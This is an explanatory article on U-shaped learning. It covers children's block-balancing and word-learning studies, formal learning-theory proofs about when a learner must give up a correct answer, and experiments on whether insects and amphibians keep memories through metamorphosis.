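Karmiloff-Smith later developed a general account of such changes, which she called representational redescription. In her account, a child first masters a task with a procedure that works but that the child cannot examine or adapt. Once performance is stable, the mind recodes this knowledge in a more general and flexible form. This happens several times, until the child can put the knowledge into words. The change therefore begins after the child has succeeded, whereas Jean Piaget, in whose laboratory she had trained, saw conflict and contradiction as the main source of progress.

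Children can get worse at a task because their first general rule leaves out information that their old procedure used. A child who follows the rule "things balance in the middle" ignores the uneven weight that a younger child feels. Karmiloff-Smith compared this with the past tense, where children apply the -ed pattern too widely.

Some of her evidence came from other skills. French-speaking children began to use the right articles and possessives between four and five, started to correct their own slips later, and could explain their choices later still. In another study, she asked children to draw a person who doesn't exist. Four- to six-year-olds changed the size or shape of body parts, while eight- to ten-year-olds also moved parts around or added parts of animals. When she asked eight of the younger children to draw a person with two heads, seven laboriously drew two whole bodies, as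 if they had to go through the whole drawing procedure for each head.

Later research undermined this interpretation of the drawings. *Children's representation of specialized skilled movements* (2024) cites several studies in which preschoolers drew with some flexibility instead of following fixed procedures. Thomas and Johnson report that Karmiloff-Smith herself eventually gave up the detailed model of phases and levels. The block results don't depend on that model, because a child who forms a simple rule and trusts it too much would behave the same way.

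#### A different route to the same answer

Six-year-olds probably still have the younger child's method of balancing by feel. They can presumably still feel a block tip, but their theory likely keeps them from acting on it. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder also observed that older children confronted with conflicting results fell back on earlier patterns of action, like those of the toddlers they had watched playing with the blocks. At least some old procedures therefore seem to survive. But these observations don't measure whether children recover the old method faster than they would learn a new one, and children may be relearning it from the blocks that fall.

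When the older children succeed again, their correct behavior also comes from a new disposition, not from a return to the old method. A nine-year-old who judges the weight before placing the block has learned something that the four-year-old never knew. Someone who recorded only whether the blocks stayed up would mistake this for the recovery of the original disposition.

### Words that sound alike

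Babies can hear small differences between speech sounds long before they talk. Stager and Werker (1997), in *Infants listen for more phonetic detail in speech perception*, tested whether infants use this ability when learning words. Infants watched an object on a screen while a loudspeaker repeated a made-up word. Once the infants began looking away more, the researchers changed the word or, if there were two objects, swapped their names. An infant who noticed the change should look longer at the new pairing than at a familiar one.

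| Infants | What they saw | Words | Familiar pairing | Changed pairing | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 aged 14 months | Two objects | "bih", "dih" | 6.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds | No |
| 16 aged 14 months | One object | "bih", "dih" | 7.1 seconds | 6.9 seconds | No |
| 16 aged 8 months | One object | "bih", "dih" | 6.4 seconds | 8.2 seconds | Yes |
| 16 aged 14 months | One object | "lif", "neem" | 8.0 seconds | 12.4 seconds | Yes |
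| 16 aged 14 months | Checkerboard | "bih", "dih" | 5.0 seconds | 7.1 seconds | Yes |

The 14-month-olds could hear the difference between "bih" and "dih", since they noticed it when they saw only a checkerboard, which infants are unlikely to treat as something with a name. They also noticed when "lif" became "neem". They failed only when similar words accompanied an object. Stager said in a University of British Columbia press release (UBC, 1997) that matching a sound to an object takes all of an infant's attention, so "some detail gets ignored."

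The release placed the recovery at three to four years of age, but later work found it much earlier. Werker, Fennell and colleagues (2002), in *Infants' Ability to Learn Phonetically Similar Words*, gave the two-object task to 16 infants at each of three ages. The 14-month-olds again failed, looking at the familiar pairing for 8.7 seconds and the swapped one for 8.5. The older infants looked significantly longer at the swapped pairing, for 11.7 seconds versus 8.5 at 17 months and 12.5 versus 9.6 at 20 months. Among the 14-month-olds, those who could say more words did better, with a correlation of 0.66 after the researchers excluded one outlier. This fits the idea that practice learning words frees up attention for their sounds, though it doesn't prove it.

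#### Were the 14-month-olds really failing to learn?

Yoshida, Fennell and colleagues (2009) changed only the test in *Fourteen-month-old infants learn similar-sounding words*. They taught 36 infants "bin" and "din" in the usual way, then showed both objects side by side and named one. The infants looked at the correct object 53.5% of the time, which was statistically significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. This fell from 56.8% in the first four trials to 49.4% in the last four.

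The effect is small, but it suggests the infants had learned something about which word belonged to which object. They may have known that "bin" was the better name for one of the objects without being sure enough to find "din" surprising. In *What Paradox?*, 44 infants of the same age also used the difference between similar words when sentences or earlier training made clear that the words were names.

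The infants could therefore hear the contrast throughout, but the original test hid their use of it in learning words. They probably had not used it for this purpose when they were younger. Werker and colleagues report that infants younger than 14 months fail the two-object task even with words as different as "lif" and "neem". The eight-month-olds who passed the one-object task could have done so just by noticing a new sound. If so, the high left side of the U measures hearing and the right side measures word learning, and no single ability got worse and then recovered.

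### When the test changes its meaning

Pauls and colleagues warn more generally that a task that requires only simple discrimination from infants may become a complex learning task for older children. The researcher then plots the scores on one graph, although the test measures different abilities at different ages. Pauls and colleagues recommend measuring the component skills separately, as Stager and Werker did with the checkerboard.

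Children may also start failing a task because they come to understand the question differently. *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems* (2022) examines a task in which someone knows where an object is and a child has to say where that person will look for it. Children pass this task, later fail it, and then pass again. The study set out to test whether they fail because they have become more sensitive to why people ask questions, so when an adult asks something so obvious, the adult seems to want a different answer. If so, the children who fail still understand what the other person knows.

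Pauls and colleagues note that a developmental curve can look different depending on whether researchers test children every day, every month or every year. Widely spaced tests can miss a short dip. Real dips may also go unpublished, because people who design tests for children often discard questions on which older children do worse, assuming that the questions are faulty.

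## Must a learner sometimes give up a correct answer in order to learn?

Children's dips in performance have several causes, and none of the evidence so far shows that the dips are necessary. Perhaps a better-designed learner could learn just as much without ever giving up a correct answer. Computer scientists have studied this question mathematically, and the answer depends on what counts as having learned.

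### Learning in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a model of learning called identification in the limit. One of his aims, according to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), was to formalize how children acquire language.

A language in this model is a set of sentences, and a grammar is a computer program that generates all the sentences of a language and nothing else. The learner is also a program. It receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time and, after each one, outputs a grammar as its current guess. The sentences can come in any order and can repeat, but every sentence of the language must appear eventually. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right, and it never receives examples of incorrect sentences.

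The learner has to succeed on every language in some collection, whatever the order of the sentences. A single language would be trivial, because the learner could output the same grammar every time. The learner does not have to know that it has succeeded. Carlucci and Case note in *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning* that Gold compared this to the situation of speakers, who can never rule out finding an error in their own grammar.

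Success can mean two things:

- In the strict sense, the learner eventually settles on one correct grammar and outputs it forever.
- In the looser sense, every grammar it outputs from some point on is correct, but it may keep switching between different correct grammars.

The two differ because many programs can generate the same language, and no algorithm can always tell whether two programs do. *When Unlearning Helps* (Baliga, Case and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which the sentences are numbers. Every computer program is assigned a number, and each language consists of the numbers of all programs that eventually stop, plus at most one other number. A learner can guess "the numbers of all programs that stop, plus every number received so far". Once any extra number has arrived, this guess is correct, but the grammar changes with each new number. To settle on one grammar, the learner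 would have to recognize which number belongs to a program that never stops, and no algorithm can do that in general.

### A U-shape, formally

Let $L$ be the language to be learned, and let $L(G_n)$ be the language that the learner's grammar generates after $n$ sentences. A U-shape occurs if, for some $i < j < k$,

$$L(G_i) = L, \qquad L(G_j) \neq L, \qquad L(G_k) = L$$

The learner guesses a correct grammar, then an incorrect one, then a correct one again. The two correct grammars can be different programs, just as a four-year-old and a nine-year-old can balance a block by different methods.

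For a small example, suppose there are only two possible languages. The small one contains "Sit" and "Run", and the large one contains "Sit", "Run" and "Jump". An eager learner starts by guessing the large language, switches to the small one after four sentences without "Jump", and switches back if "Jump" arrives. A cautious learner guesses the small language until "Jump" arrives. Here is what they do when the language is the large one and "Jump" comes fifth:

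| Sentence received | Eager learner's guess | Cautious learner's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sit | Large (correct) | Small (wrong) |
| Run | Large (correct) | Small (wrong) |
| Sit | Large (correct) | Small (wrong) |
| Run | Small (wrong) | Small (wrong) |
| Jump | Large (correct) | Large (correct) |

Both learners always succeed in the end. Only the eager one shows U-shaped learning, although the cautious one is wrong for longer on this sequence.

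The eager learner can't avoid the dip by waiting longer to switch. If the language is the small one, "Jump" will never come, so the learner must eventually switch. An opponent who chooses the order of the sentences can hold back "Jump" until it does. Any learner that masters both languages but guesses the large one before receiving "Jump" will therefore dip on some sequence.

The cautious learner shows that a dip is never necessary with two languages, and Baliga and colleagues show that the same is true of any finite number. A learner can list the languages so that none contains all of a later one. For each pair, it picks a sentence that the later language has and the earlier one lacks, and it rules out the earlier language when that sentence arrives. It always guesses the first language it has not ruled out, so it only moves down the list and never returns to a guess it has abandoned. If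 a third language added "Swim" to the other three sentences, the learner would guess the large language after receiving "Jump" and the third after receiving both "Jump" and "Swim".

This method can fail with infinitely many languages. Gold proved that no learner can master a collection that contains an infinite language and all its finite subsets. A teacher could repeat one sentence until the learner guesses the language containing only that sentence, then add a second sentence until it guesses the language containing only those two, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the matching guess, it has failed to learn that finite language. If it always does, it eventually receives every sentence of the infinite language but never stops guessing finite ones.

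### When the learner must settle on one grammar

Under the strict definition, U-shapes are never necessary. Baliga and colleagues prove this by converting any successful learner into one that never gives up a correct answer. When the original learner guesses a grammar, the new learner outputs a modified version of it. The modified grammar generates the same sentences, but it also searches for a sequence of them that would make the original learner change its guess. If it finds one, it starts generating every possible sentence.

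Suppose the modified program is correct. Then its search never succeeds, so no further sentences of the language can make the learner abandon that guess. If the search does succeed, the program generates far too much and was never correct, so dropping it is not a dip. (This assumes that the set of all possible sentences is not one of the languages to be learned. Baliga and colleagues handle that case separately.)

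The conversion makes the first three guesses of the eager learner above wrong, because a few more sentences without "Jump" would have changed them. The new learner avoids the dip by becoming right later, not by keeping a correct answer that the old learner would have dropped.

Baliga and colleagues show that a broader ban, under which a strict learner may never return to any abandoned guess, right or wrong, makes some collections unlearnable. If the learner may return to each guess once, it can again learn everything it could without the ban. A strict learner can therefore always avoid giving up a correct answer, but to do so it must sometimes return to a wrong one.

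### When the learner may keep changing grammars

The conversion does not work under the looser definition, because a learner that changes its grammar may still be guessing the same language, and no algorithm can check this in general. Some collections can be learned in the looser sense only with U-shapes. Baliga and colleagues trace this result to a 1994 proof by Mark Fulk, Sanjay Jain and Daniel Osherson.

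Carlucci and Case explain that proofs of this kind build on the argument about the small and large languages. The prover finds a finite run of sentences after which a learner guesses a language larger than the set of sentences it has received, and puts both that language and that set into the collection. This forces the learner to dip. The rest of the proof ensures that some learner can still master the whole collection.

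The argument is simpler for a definition between the two, in which the learner must end up using at most a certain number of correct grammars, say two, but may alternate between them forever. Case had shown that each increase in this number makes more collections learnable. Carlucci, Case and colleagues (2004) prove in *U-shaped learning may be necessary* that this advantage disappears if the learner may not dip.

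Take a learner that succeeds in this intermediate sense and never dips. Suppose it outputs the grammars

$$A,\ B,\ C,\ B,\ C,\ B,\ C,\ \ldots$$

where $A$ is wrong and $B$ and $C$ are both correct. A second learner watches the first and changes its guess only when the first outputs a grammar it has never used before. The second learner therefore outputs $A, B, C, C, C, \ldots$ and settles on $C$.

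The second learner always settles on one grammar, because the first uses only finitely many. This grammar is the last new one that the first learner outputs. Either the first learner goes on using it, or it appeared after a correct grammar. It is correct in both cases, because a learner that never dips outputs only correct grammars after its first correct one. The second learner therefore succeeds in the strict sense. The argument fails if the first learner can dip. If it outputs $B, D, B, B, B, \ldots$ and $D$ is wrong, the second learner settles on $D$.

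So any collection that requires two grammars also requires dips. In one such collection, the sentences are again numbers. Each language includes the number of at least one program that generates it, and every such number is among the language's two smallest. A learner can treat the two smallest numbers it has received as candidate grammars and output whichever fits the sentences better so far. If both are correct, it may alternate between them forever. No learner can master this collection by settling on one grammar, so every learner that masters it with two must dip on some sequence.

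For collections that need at most two correct grammars, a learner can still avoid U-shapes if it may switch among any number of correct grammars. But Case explains in *Theory of U-Shaped Learning* that there is a collection that a learner can master with at most three correct grammars, but that no learner can master without a U-shape, however many correct grammars it ends up using.

### Learners that forget

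All these learners have access to every sentence they have received. Carlucci and Case point out that such a learner can also recompute all its earlier guesses. When it abandons a correct grammar, that grammar is therefore hidden, not erased. People forget, so learners with limited memory are more realistic, and the results for them are mixed:

- **A learner that knows only its last guess and the current sentence** never needs a U-shape, as Case and Moelius (2008) proved in *U-shaped, iterative, and iterative-with-counter learning*. They note that it can master many useful collections despite its poor memory. But Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, show that it can fail on a collection of just three languages.
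- **A learner with a fixed number of memory states** gains nothing from U-shapes if it has two states. With three, it can master some collections that no learner with a fixed number of states, however large, can master without dips.
- **A learner with no memory that may ask whether a particular sentence has come up before** can master some collections with one question per step, but only if it dips. Allowing it any larger fixed number of questions does not remove the need.

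More memory therefore doesn't always make U-shapes less necessary. Carlucci and Case suspect that U-shapes are necessary for learners that can store a few past sentences along with their last guess, but they leave the question open.

### From theorems to children

Whether these results apply to people depends first on which definition of success fits human learning. Gold favored the strict one, but Baliga and colleagues note that researchers had apparently not yet considered the looser one when he wrote. Carlucci and Case find the strict definition too restrictive and the looser one too permissive, since the looser one allows infinitely many grammars, including some too large to fit in a human head. They consider the intermediate definition more realistic. No experiment can yet show whether a person who speaks correctly relies on one internal grammar or alternates between several. If people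 settle on one, the theorems give no reason to think that they need to give up a correct grammar in order to learn.

The formal U-shape also differs from a child's dip. "Correct" in the theorems means having a grammar for the entire language, but a child who says "went" has only one verb right. Carlucci and Case think it is not far-fetched that young children have a correct grammar early on, because biology may narrow the possible grammars. The evidence for this is weak. Adam, for instance, usually left the past-tense ending off regular verbs before he began to overregularize. If his grammar was wrong all along, his return to the correct irregular forms was not a U-shape in the formal sense.

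Producing correct sentences is also easier than identifying the grammar, which is the task that the theorems about U-shapes concern. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 2024 result that a learner with full memory can eventually produce only new, correct sentences for any collection of infinite languages that can be put in a numbered list.

Carlucci and Case acknowledge that their argument reverses the order seen in children. The learner in the proof first guesses too large a language, then learns the finite set, and finally returns to the larger language. Children get the exceptions right first and overgeneralize later.

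The collections that require dips are artificial too, since many consist of languages that contain descriptions of their own grammars. Case has proposed that wherever such a self-referential example exists, natural ones do as well. Carlucci and Case compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, whose first examples were also self-referential. Mathematicians took more than forty years to find natural ones. The comparison is a reason to keep looking for natural collections that require dips, but it is not evidence that human languages form one. If the human mind allows only finitely many possible languages, a learner with enough memory could master them all without a dip.

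The theorems concern which collections of languages a learner can master at all from an endless stream of sentences. A U-shape is "necessary" only in the sense that every successful learner dips on at least one language for at least one order of sentences, and possibly no child ever encounters that order. Even where U-shapes are necessary, the theorems don't establish how often they occur, how deep the dips are or how long they last.

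This also weakens a test that Baliga and colleagues suggest. They write that if even one bright child showed no U-shaped learning in any area, we might conclude that humans don't need it. But that child might have heard things in a convenient order.

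## Do insects and amphibians remember through metamorphosis what they learned before it?

An insect that undergoes complete metamorphosis develops from larva to pupa to adult, largely rebuilding its body and brain. Few other animals change their brains so much, apart from flatworms that regrow their heads. A caterpillar that has learned to avoid an odor is therefore a good subject for testing whether a learned disposition can survive a reorganization of the brain.

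Caterpillar experiments can also rule out relearning, which is hard to do with children because they keep hearing "went" throughout the dip. A researcher can keep a trained caterpillar away from both the odor and the punishment until it has become a moth. If the moth then avoids the odor at its first test, some trace of what it learned must have survived in the pupa.

Remembering through metamorphosis is not U-shaped learning in the strict sense. A pupa can't move away from an odor, so researchers can test the insect only before and after the pupal stage and can't measure a dip in performance between the two.

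### Where a fly stores what it learns about odors

Biologists know most about this in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which learns about odors both as a larva and as an adult. It does so in the mushroom body, a structure on each side of the brain. Truman, Price and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila reveals a strategy for evolving a larval brain*, describe the main parts:

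- Kenyon cells receive signals about odors. A larva has hundreds of them and an adult has thousands.
- Input neurons, most of which release dopamine, carry signals of reward or punishment.
- Output neurons push the insect toward an odor or away from it.

Each odor activates its own subset of the Kenyon cells. If a shock arrives at the same time, input neurons release dopamine where those cells connect to the output neurons. The dopamine changes these connections so that the odor has a weaker effect on output neurons that promote approach. The next time the fly smells the odor, the neurons that promote avoidance influence its behavior more than those that promote approach.

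The memory is thus a change in particular connections. It is useful to the adult only if the odor still activates the same Kenyon cells, those cells still connect to the same output neurons, and those neurons still bias the fly toward the same response.

### What happens to the circuit in the pupa

Most of a larva's neurons survive metamorphosis, but many change function. *The making of a maggot brain* (Thum and Gerber, 2023) explains why. A grasshopper hatches as a small, wingless version of the adult, with essentially an adult brain. A fly larva hatches with only about a tenth as many working neurons as the adult, so it fills the gaps with neurons that will later serve other functions. One output neuron, for example, takes part in learning while the fly is a larva. In the pupa it withdraws from the mushroom body and joins a region that the adult uses for navigation.

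Truman and colleagues followed the input and output neurons that divide the larval mushroom body into ten compartments. They determined what happened to 28 of the 32 types. Some input neurons die. Twelve of the neurons stay in the mushroom body in altered form, and others leave it for different circuits. The larva's Kenyon cells prune their branches and grow new ones, and thousands of new Kenyon cells join them.

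Even the neurons that survive metamorphosis tend to connect to different neurons afterward. In the larva, stimulating an input neuron called DAN-d1 together with an odor trains the animal to avoid that odor for a short time. DAN-d1 does this through a particular output neuron. Both neurons survive into the adult, but the output neuron now gets its input from DAN-c1 instead, which cannot produce this kind of avoidance in the larva but can in the adult.

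In the parts of the mushroom body where such memories form, Truman and colleagues found no pairing of input and output neurons that lasts from larva to adult. Pairings persist only in the calyx, where Kenyon cells receive odor signals. They also looked at seven output neurons that work in both stages and could have 42 connections among themselves. The larva has 7 of these connections and the adult has 13, but only 3 occur in both. If the two stages were wired independently, about 42 × (7/42) × (13/42), or 2.2, would overlap, so 3 is hardly more than expected by chance.

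This is strong evidence against the simplest way for a fly to carry a memory through the pupa, which would be to keep the relevant connections intact. But Truman and colleagues point out that a memory could survive in more complex pathways that they did not examine. Testing whether it does would require experiments on behavior.

### Moths that avoid what they learned to avoid as caterpillars

The best-known positive result comes from the tobacco hornworm, *Manduca sexta*, a large moth whose caterpillar passes through five stages separated by molts. In *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008) exposed caterpillars eight times to the odor of ethyl acetate, a common solvent, each time followed by a mild electric shock. They then put each caterpillar in a Y-shaped apparatus with scented air in one arm and ordinary air in the other, and noted where it was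 after ten minutes. About four to five weeks after training, they tested the moths in the same apparatus.

| Training | Tested as caterpillars | Tested as moths |
|---|---|---|
| Odor then shock, in the fifth stage | 78% avoided the odor (41 animals) | 77% avoided it (27 animals) |
| Odor then shock, in the third stage | 81% avoided it, two molts later (32 animals) | No significant avoidance (15 animals) |
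| Odor alone, shock alone, or neither | No preference (29 to 46 animals per group) | No preference (23 to 31 animals per group) |

The control groups showed that the shock alone did not make caterpillars wary of everything, and that repeated exposure alone did not make them dislike the odor. Caterpillars that received the shock before the odor also did not learn to avoid the odor, so the avoidance depended on the odor predicting the shock.

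The sample was only 27 moths, of which 77%, or about 21, avoided the odor. This result is very unlikely if they were choosing at random (the probability is about 0.005), but it is compatible with a true avoidance rate anywhere from roughly 58% to 91%. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that many moths still avoided the odor than that their memory was undiminished.

Blackiston and colleagues also concluded that individual preferences had lasted, but their comparison shows little beyond the fact that the group remembered. Of the trained caterpillars that had chosen ordinary air, 80% chose it again as moths, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. However, 77% of all the trained moths chose ordinary air, so one would expect a figure close to 80% even if a caterpillar's choice did not predict its choice as a moth.

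#### Could the moths have been smelling leftovers?

An adult insect can respond to an odor from its larval life without remembering it. If traces of a chemical cling to the pupa, the adult smells the chemical as it emerges and may get used to it or become attracted to it. Biologists call this explanation chemical legacy.

The possibility that traces of an odor stay with the animal through metamorphosis undermines much of the older work. *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila* (Poppinga, Mika and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case from 1939, in which fruit fly larvae grew up on food containing peppermint oil and the adults preferred the smell of peppermint. The experimenter had washed the larvae and pupae in distilled water, but some of the oil could have remained on or inside them. Some later studies confirmed the effect and others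 did not.

Barron and Corbet, in *Preimaginal conditioning in Drosophila revisited*, exposed fly larvae to an odor and tested them as adults in two kinds of apparatus. Neither apparatus gave evidence that learning had survived metamorphosis, but one revealed an effect of menthol contamination from the larval surroundings. Blackiston and colleagues describe how washing or scenting the pupal cases can distinguish surviving memory from contamination. When researchers washed the pupal cases of flies raised on menthol, the adults were no longer attracted to menthol. When they put menthol on the cases of flies never exposed to it, the adults became more attracted to it.

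Blackiston and colleagues applied the same checks to their moths. They washed the pupae of trained caterpillars, and the moths still avoided ethyl acetate. They put a gel containing ethyl acetate on the pupae of untrained caterpillars, and the moths did not avoid it. Ethyl acetate also evaporates quickly, and the caterpillars had breathed it rather than eaten it. Leftover chemicals are therefore a poor explanation for these results.

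#### Why did early training not carry over?

Caterpillars that learned to avoid an odor in the third larval stage still avoided it in the fifth, 10 to 14 days and two molts later, but showed no significant aversion as moths. Blackiston and colleagues suggest that this memory was stored in a different part of the mushroom body from memories formed in the fifth stage. In fruit flies, one class of Kenyon cells forms early and loses its branches in the pupa, while another forms late in larval life and keeps them. If moths develop in a similar way, a memory from the third stage would depend on the early cells and disappear with their branches, while one from the fifth stage could be stored in the late cells.

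Later work on flies makes this less convincing. According to Truman and colleagues, the working mushroom body of a fly larva contains only the early class of Kenyon cells, and neurons born during larval life stop developing soon after birth and mature only in the pupa. A fly larva is therefore unlikely to store anything in the late cells, but nobody has traced the individual cells in the moth.

The group may also simply have been too small. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 12 of the 15 moths had chosen ordinary air. If the true rate of avoidance were 77%, as in the other group, a sample of 15 would reach that number only about half the time. These moths had also gone 10 to 14 days longer since their training, which is the time between the two larval stages. The contrast between early and late training needs a larger experiment before it can support a theory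 about where the memory is.

### A fruit fly result that failed to replicate

The main positive evidence in fruit flies comes from *Memory through metamorphosis in normal and mutant Drosophila* (Tully, Cambiazo and Kruse, 1994). It reports that larvae given electric shocks in the presence of an odor during their third and last stage still avoided the odor as adults eight days later. Odor alone or shock alone had no such effect. Two strains of mutant flies with poor memories showed no learning as larvae and no avoidance as adults, as would be expected if the adults' behavior depended on memory.

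This result has always been hard to square with the anatomy, and in August 2026 Poppinga and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce it. They trained larvae with two odors, one of which came with a shock, and later let them choose between the two. For each group they calculated

$$\text{preference} = \frac{N_{\text{punished}} - N_{\text{other}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

where $N_{\text{punished}}$ is the number of animals on the side of the odor that had come with the shock and $N_{\text{other}}$ is the number on the side of the other odor. A negative value means avoidance. They then trained another group with the odors swapped and averaged the two values.

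The averaging removes the effect of any natural liking for one of the odors. Suppose 100 flies remember nothing but like the first odor, so 70 go to it and 30 go to the second. Their preference is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4 if the first odor was the punished one and (30 − 70)/100 = −0.4 if the second was. The average is zero, the correct score for flies without a memory.

Poppinga and colleagues first made sure that the larvae had formed a lasting memory. After one round of training, larvae avoided the punished odor immediately but not five hours later. Larvae that fed on sugar for an hour and then had five rounds of training, with 15-minute rests between rounds, still avoided it after five hours. Other larvae given the same training showed no sign of the memory as adults, three to four days after emerging.

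#### Blocking the pruning

If larval memories disappear because the Kenyon cells lose their branches, a fly that keeps the branches might keep the memory. Poppinga and colleagues tested this by genetically altering the main larval class of Kenyon cells to block the hormone signal that starts this pruning. The altered flies kept much of the larval structure as adults. As larvae, they learned as well as others and remembered for at least five hours, but like unaltered flies, they showed no memory as adults.

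They repeated the experiment with a strong salt solution instead of the shock, since a larva is more likely to encounter salt than electricity in nature. This time they trained about 60 larvae together, tested half of them five hours later and let the other half develop into adults. The larvae remembered, but the adults did not when tested five to seven days after emerging. Adults from groups whose larvae had remembered well did no better than the rest. Across the shock and salt experiments, none of the nine sets of adults tested showed significant avoidance.

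So the pruning of these Kenyon cells can't be the only obstacle. The input and output neurons may still have changed synaptic partners, and a preserved branch doesn't help if the neuron it used to contact has moved elsewhere. Poppinga and colleagues do not yet know how well blocking the pruning protects the rest of the circuit.

#### How much the new result settles

Differences in timing and training might explain why the two studies got different results. Tully and colleagues tested flies two to three days after they emerged, and Poppinga and colleagues acknowledge that a memory might last into the first days of adult life and then fade before their own tests. Tully and colleagues also used eight rounds of training, while Poppinga and colleagues used five. Poppinga and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, because their larvae remembered about as well as Tully's. But larvae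 that score alike soon after training may not remember for equally long. In Poppinga and colleagues' experiment, larvae avoided the odor immediately after one round of training but had stopped within five hours.

The shock experiment also used different odor strengths for larvae and adults. The larvae learned with undiluted benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, but the adults smelled it at one part in a hundred because the full strength repels them. An odor may smell different to a fly at such different strengths. However, the salt experiment used the same strengths for larvae and adults and still found no memory, so the difference in strength is probably not the reason.

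The more basic limitation is that all these tests were direct, so a fly that kept a memory but could not retrieve it would fail them too. The paper's summary concludes that metamorphosis erases the memories, but its discussion acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish complete loss from a failure to retrieve them.

To find out whether the memory is gone or only hidden, researchers could try the shock-free reminders that Yang and colleagues used on adult flies, or retrain the adults briefly and see whether they learn faster than flies with no earlier training. Until someone does this, the anatomy is the best reason to think the memory is gone, because it is hard to see which connections could still hold it.

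The claim that fruit flies remember through metamorphosis currently rests on a 1994 result that experiments in 2026 failed to replicate. The new experiments are more varied than the old one and agree with what is known about the fly's brain, so the safer conclusion is that adult flies do not show this kind of memory. The new experiments did not test whether flies retain memories of rewards.

### Beetles, wasps and other insects

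The fly result can't be generalized to all insects. Poppinga and colleagues list reports of memories that survive metamorphosis in two species of mealworm beetle, in houseflies, in a second moth and in a parasitic wasp. The houseflies raised in scented sawdust preferred the same scent as adults. Blackiston and colleagues consider the evidence from some beetles, wasps and ants convincing because the experimenters made sure that the adults had not been exposed to leftover chemicals. They also considered the 1994 fly study convincing on these grounds, which is a reason for some caution about the other studies, few of which have been repeated as thoroughly.

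There are anatomical reasons to expect species to differ. Truman and colleagues note that moths and beetles spend longer developing in the egg than fruit flies do and hatch with a more complex nervous system. Moths and beetles probably have less need to recruit neurons for temporary roles in the larva, so more of the larval circuit could last into the adult. Mealworm beetles also keep adding Kenyon cells as adults, and Poppinga and colleagues suggest that the beetles' pattern of brain development may allow larval memories to persist. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has yet traced a particular memory through the brain of a beetle or moth.

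### Three salamanders that stopped being tame

Amphibians have no pupa. A tadpole or young salamander stays active while it loses its gills and takes on its adult form, so an observer can follow its behavior almost day by day.

*Loss of Memory in Salamanders at Metamorphosis* (1949), a short article in a New Zealand journal, summarizes Major S. S. Flower's 1927 account of three newborn European spotted salamanders. Flower kept them in separate jars and gave each a good deal of attention. They lost their fear, took food from him and eventually drew his attention when hungry by moving about and sending up bubbles. As metamorphosis approached, they swam to his hand for earthworms.

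Each salamander changed on the day its gills disappeared. It tried to escape when Flower came near, struggled if he picked it up and refused to eat. He had to tame all three again, as if he had just caught them in the wild, and this took several weeks.

The three animals finished metamorphosis on different days while their surroundings stayed the same, so a disturbance in the room can't easily explain why each became fearful when it did. But there were only three of them, and the same person tamed them, watched them and judged the result. The article describes the change as a complete loss of memory, which the behavior does not establish. A salamander that has just lost its gills may be more easily frightened or have less appetite, and either could hide a memory of being tamed. To learn whether any memory was left, Flower would have needed to compare how long it took to re-tame these salamanders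 with how long it took to tame others of the same age that had never had a keeper.

### Newts and frogs that remembered

Later experiments with trained amphibians found the opposite. Hershkowitz and Samuel (1973), in *The retention of learning during metamorphosis of the crested newt (Triturus cristatus)*, taught newt larvae to make a simple choice for a food reward, and the animals kept the preference as adults. The newts' natural preferences did not change significantly at metamorphosis. Such a change could have been mistaken for remembering or forgetting.

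*Retention over metamorphosis in the African claw-toed frog* (1977) measures savings in relearning. It reports five experiments in which the frog *Xenopus laevis* learned to avoid something unpleasant. After all the animals had reached a similar level of performance, some went through metamorphosis before retraining. Others waited equally long before retraining, but their wait fell entirely before or entirely after metamorphosis.

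The frogs that had gone through metamorphosis retained about as much as those that had spent the same time as frogs, so metamorphosis did no more harm to memory for this task than the passage of time. They retained more than the animals that had spent the same time as young tadpoles. Control groups indicated that a significant part of these differences reflected memory for the task, rather than differences in how strongly animals of different ages react.

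This is better evidence than Flower's salamanders because it separates the effect of metamorphosis from the effect of waiting.

#### Odors from the egg

Some frogs appear to keep preferences formed even earlier, in the egg. In experiments reported in 1992, Peter Hepper and Bruce Waldman injected orange or citral, a lemon-scented substance, into the eggs of common frogs and wood frogs. The tadpoles later preferred the odor they had encountered before hatching and could tell it from an unfamiliar one. Those that showed the preference as tadpoles kept it after metamorphosis. Odors in the water around the eggs also affected what tadpoles preferred, so the effect does not depend on injection.

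The frogs had only been exposed to the odor, with no reward or punishment, so their learning was simpler than the moths'. Leftover chemicals also need to be ruled out, because a substance injected into an egg could remain in the animal's body. The frogs' preference for the specific odor does not rule this out, since a trace of orange in the body could produce the same preference as a memory of it.

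The thesis *Influence of sex and larval experience on cognitive performance in a frog* shows that an animal can retain something from training through metamorphosis without retaining the intended lesson. Tadpoles had to use a visual cue to choose the correct arm of a Y-shaped maze. Neither the tadpoles nor the frogs learned to do this, but both became faster at finding the arm with food, and frogs that had been in the maze as tadpoles did better than frogs new to it. The experienced frogs seem to have retained a readiness to explore the maze, or some familiarity with it, but no rule about the cue.

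### Does a bold tadpole become a bold frog?

A disposition need not be learned. Some animals are consistently quicker than others to leave a shelter or explore a new place, and biologists have asked whether such differences survive metamorphosis. To measure them, they test each animal several times and calculate the repeatability:

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}$$

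Here $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between individuals and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in one individual's behavior from test to test. If $R$ is 0.2, a fifth of the variation comes from lasting differences between animals, and the rest comes from the same animal behaving differently on different days.

Bégué, Tschirren and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioural consistency across metamorphosis in a neotropical poison frog*, tested 46 tadpoles four times each and could follow 17 of them through metamorphosis for three more tests. They concluded that boldness and exploration persist. For instance, tadpoles that left a shelter sooner tended to become frogs that also left sooner, with a correlation of 0.42.

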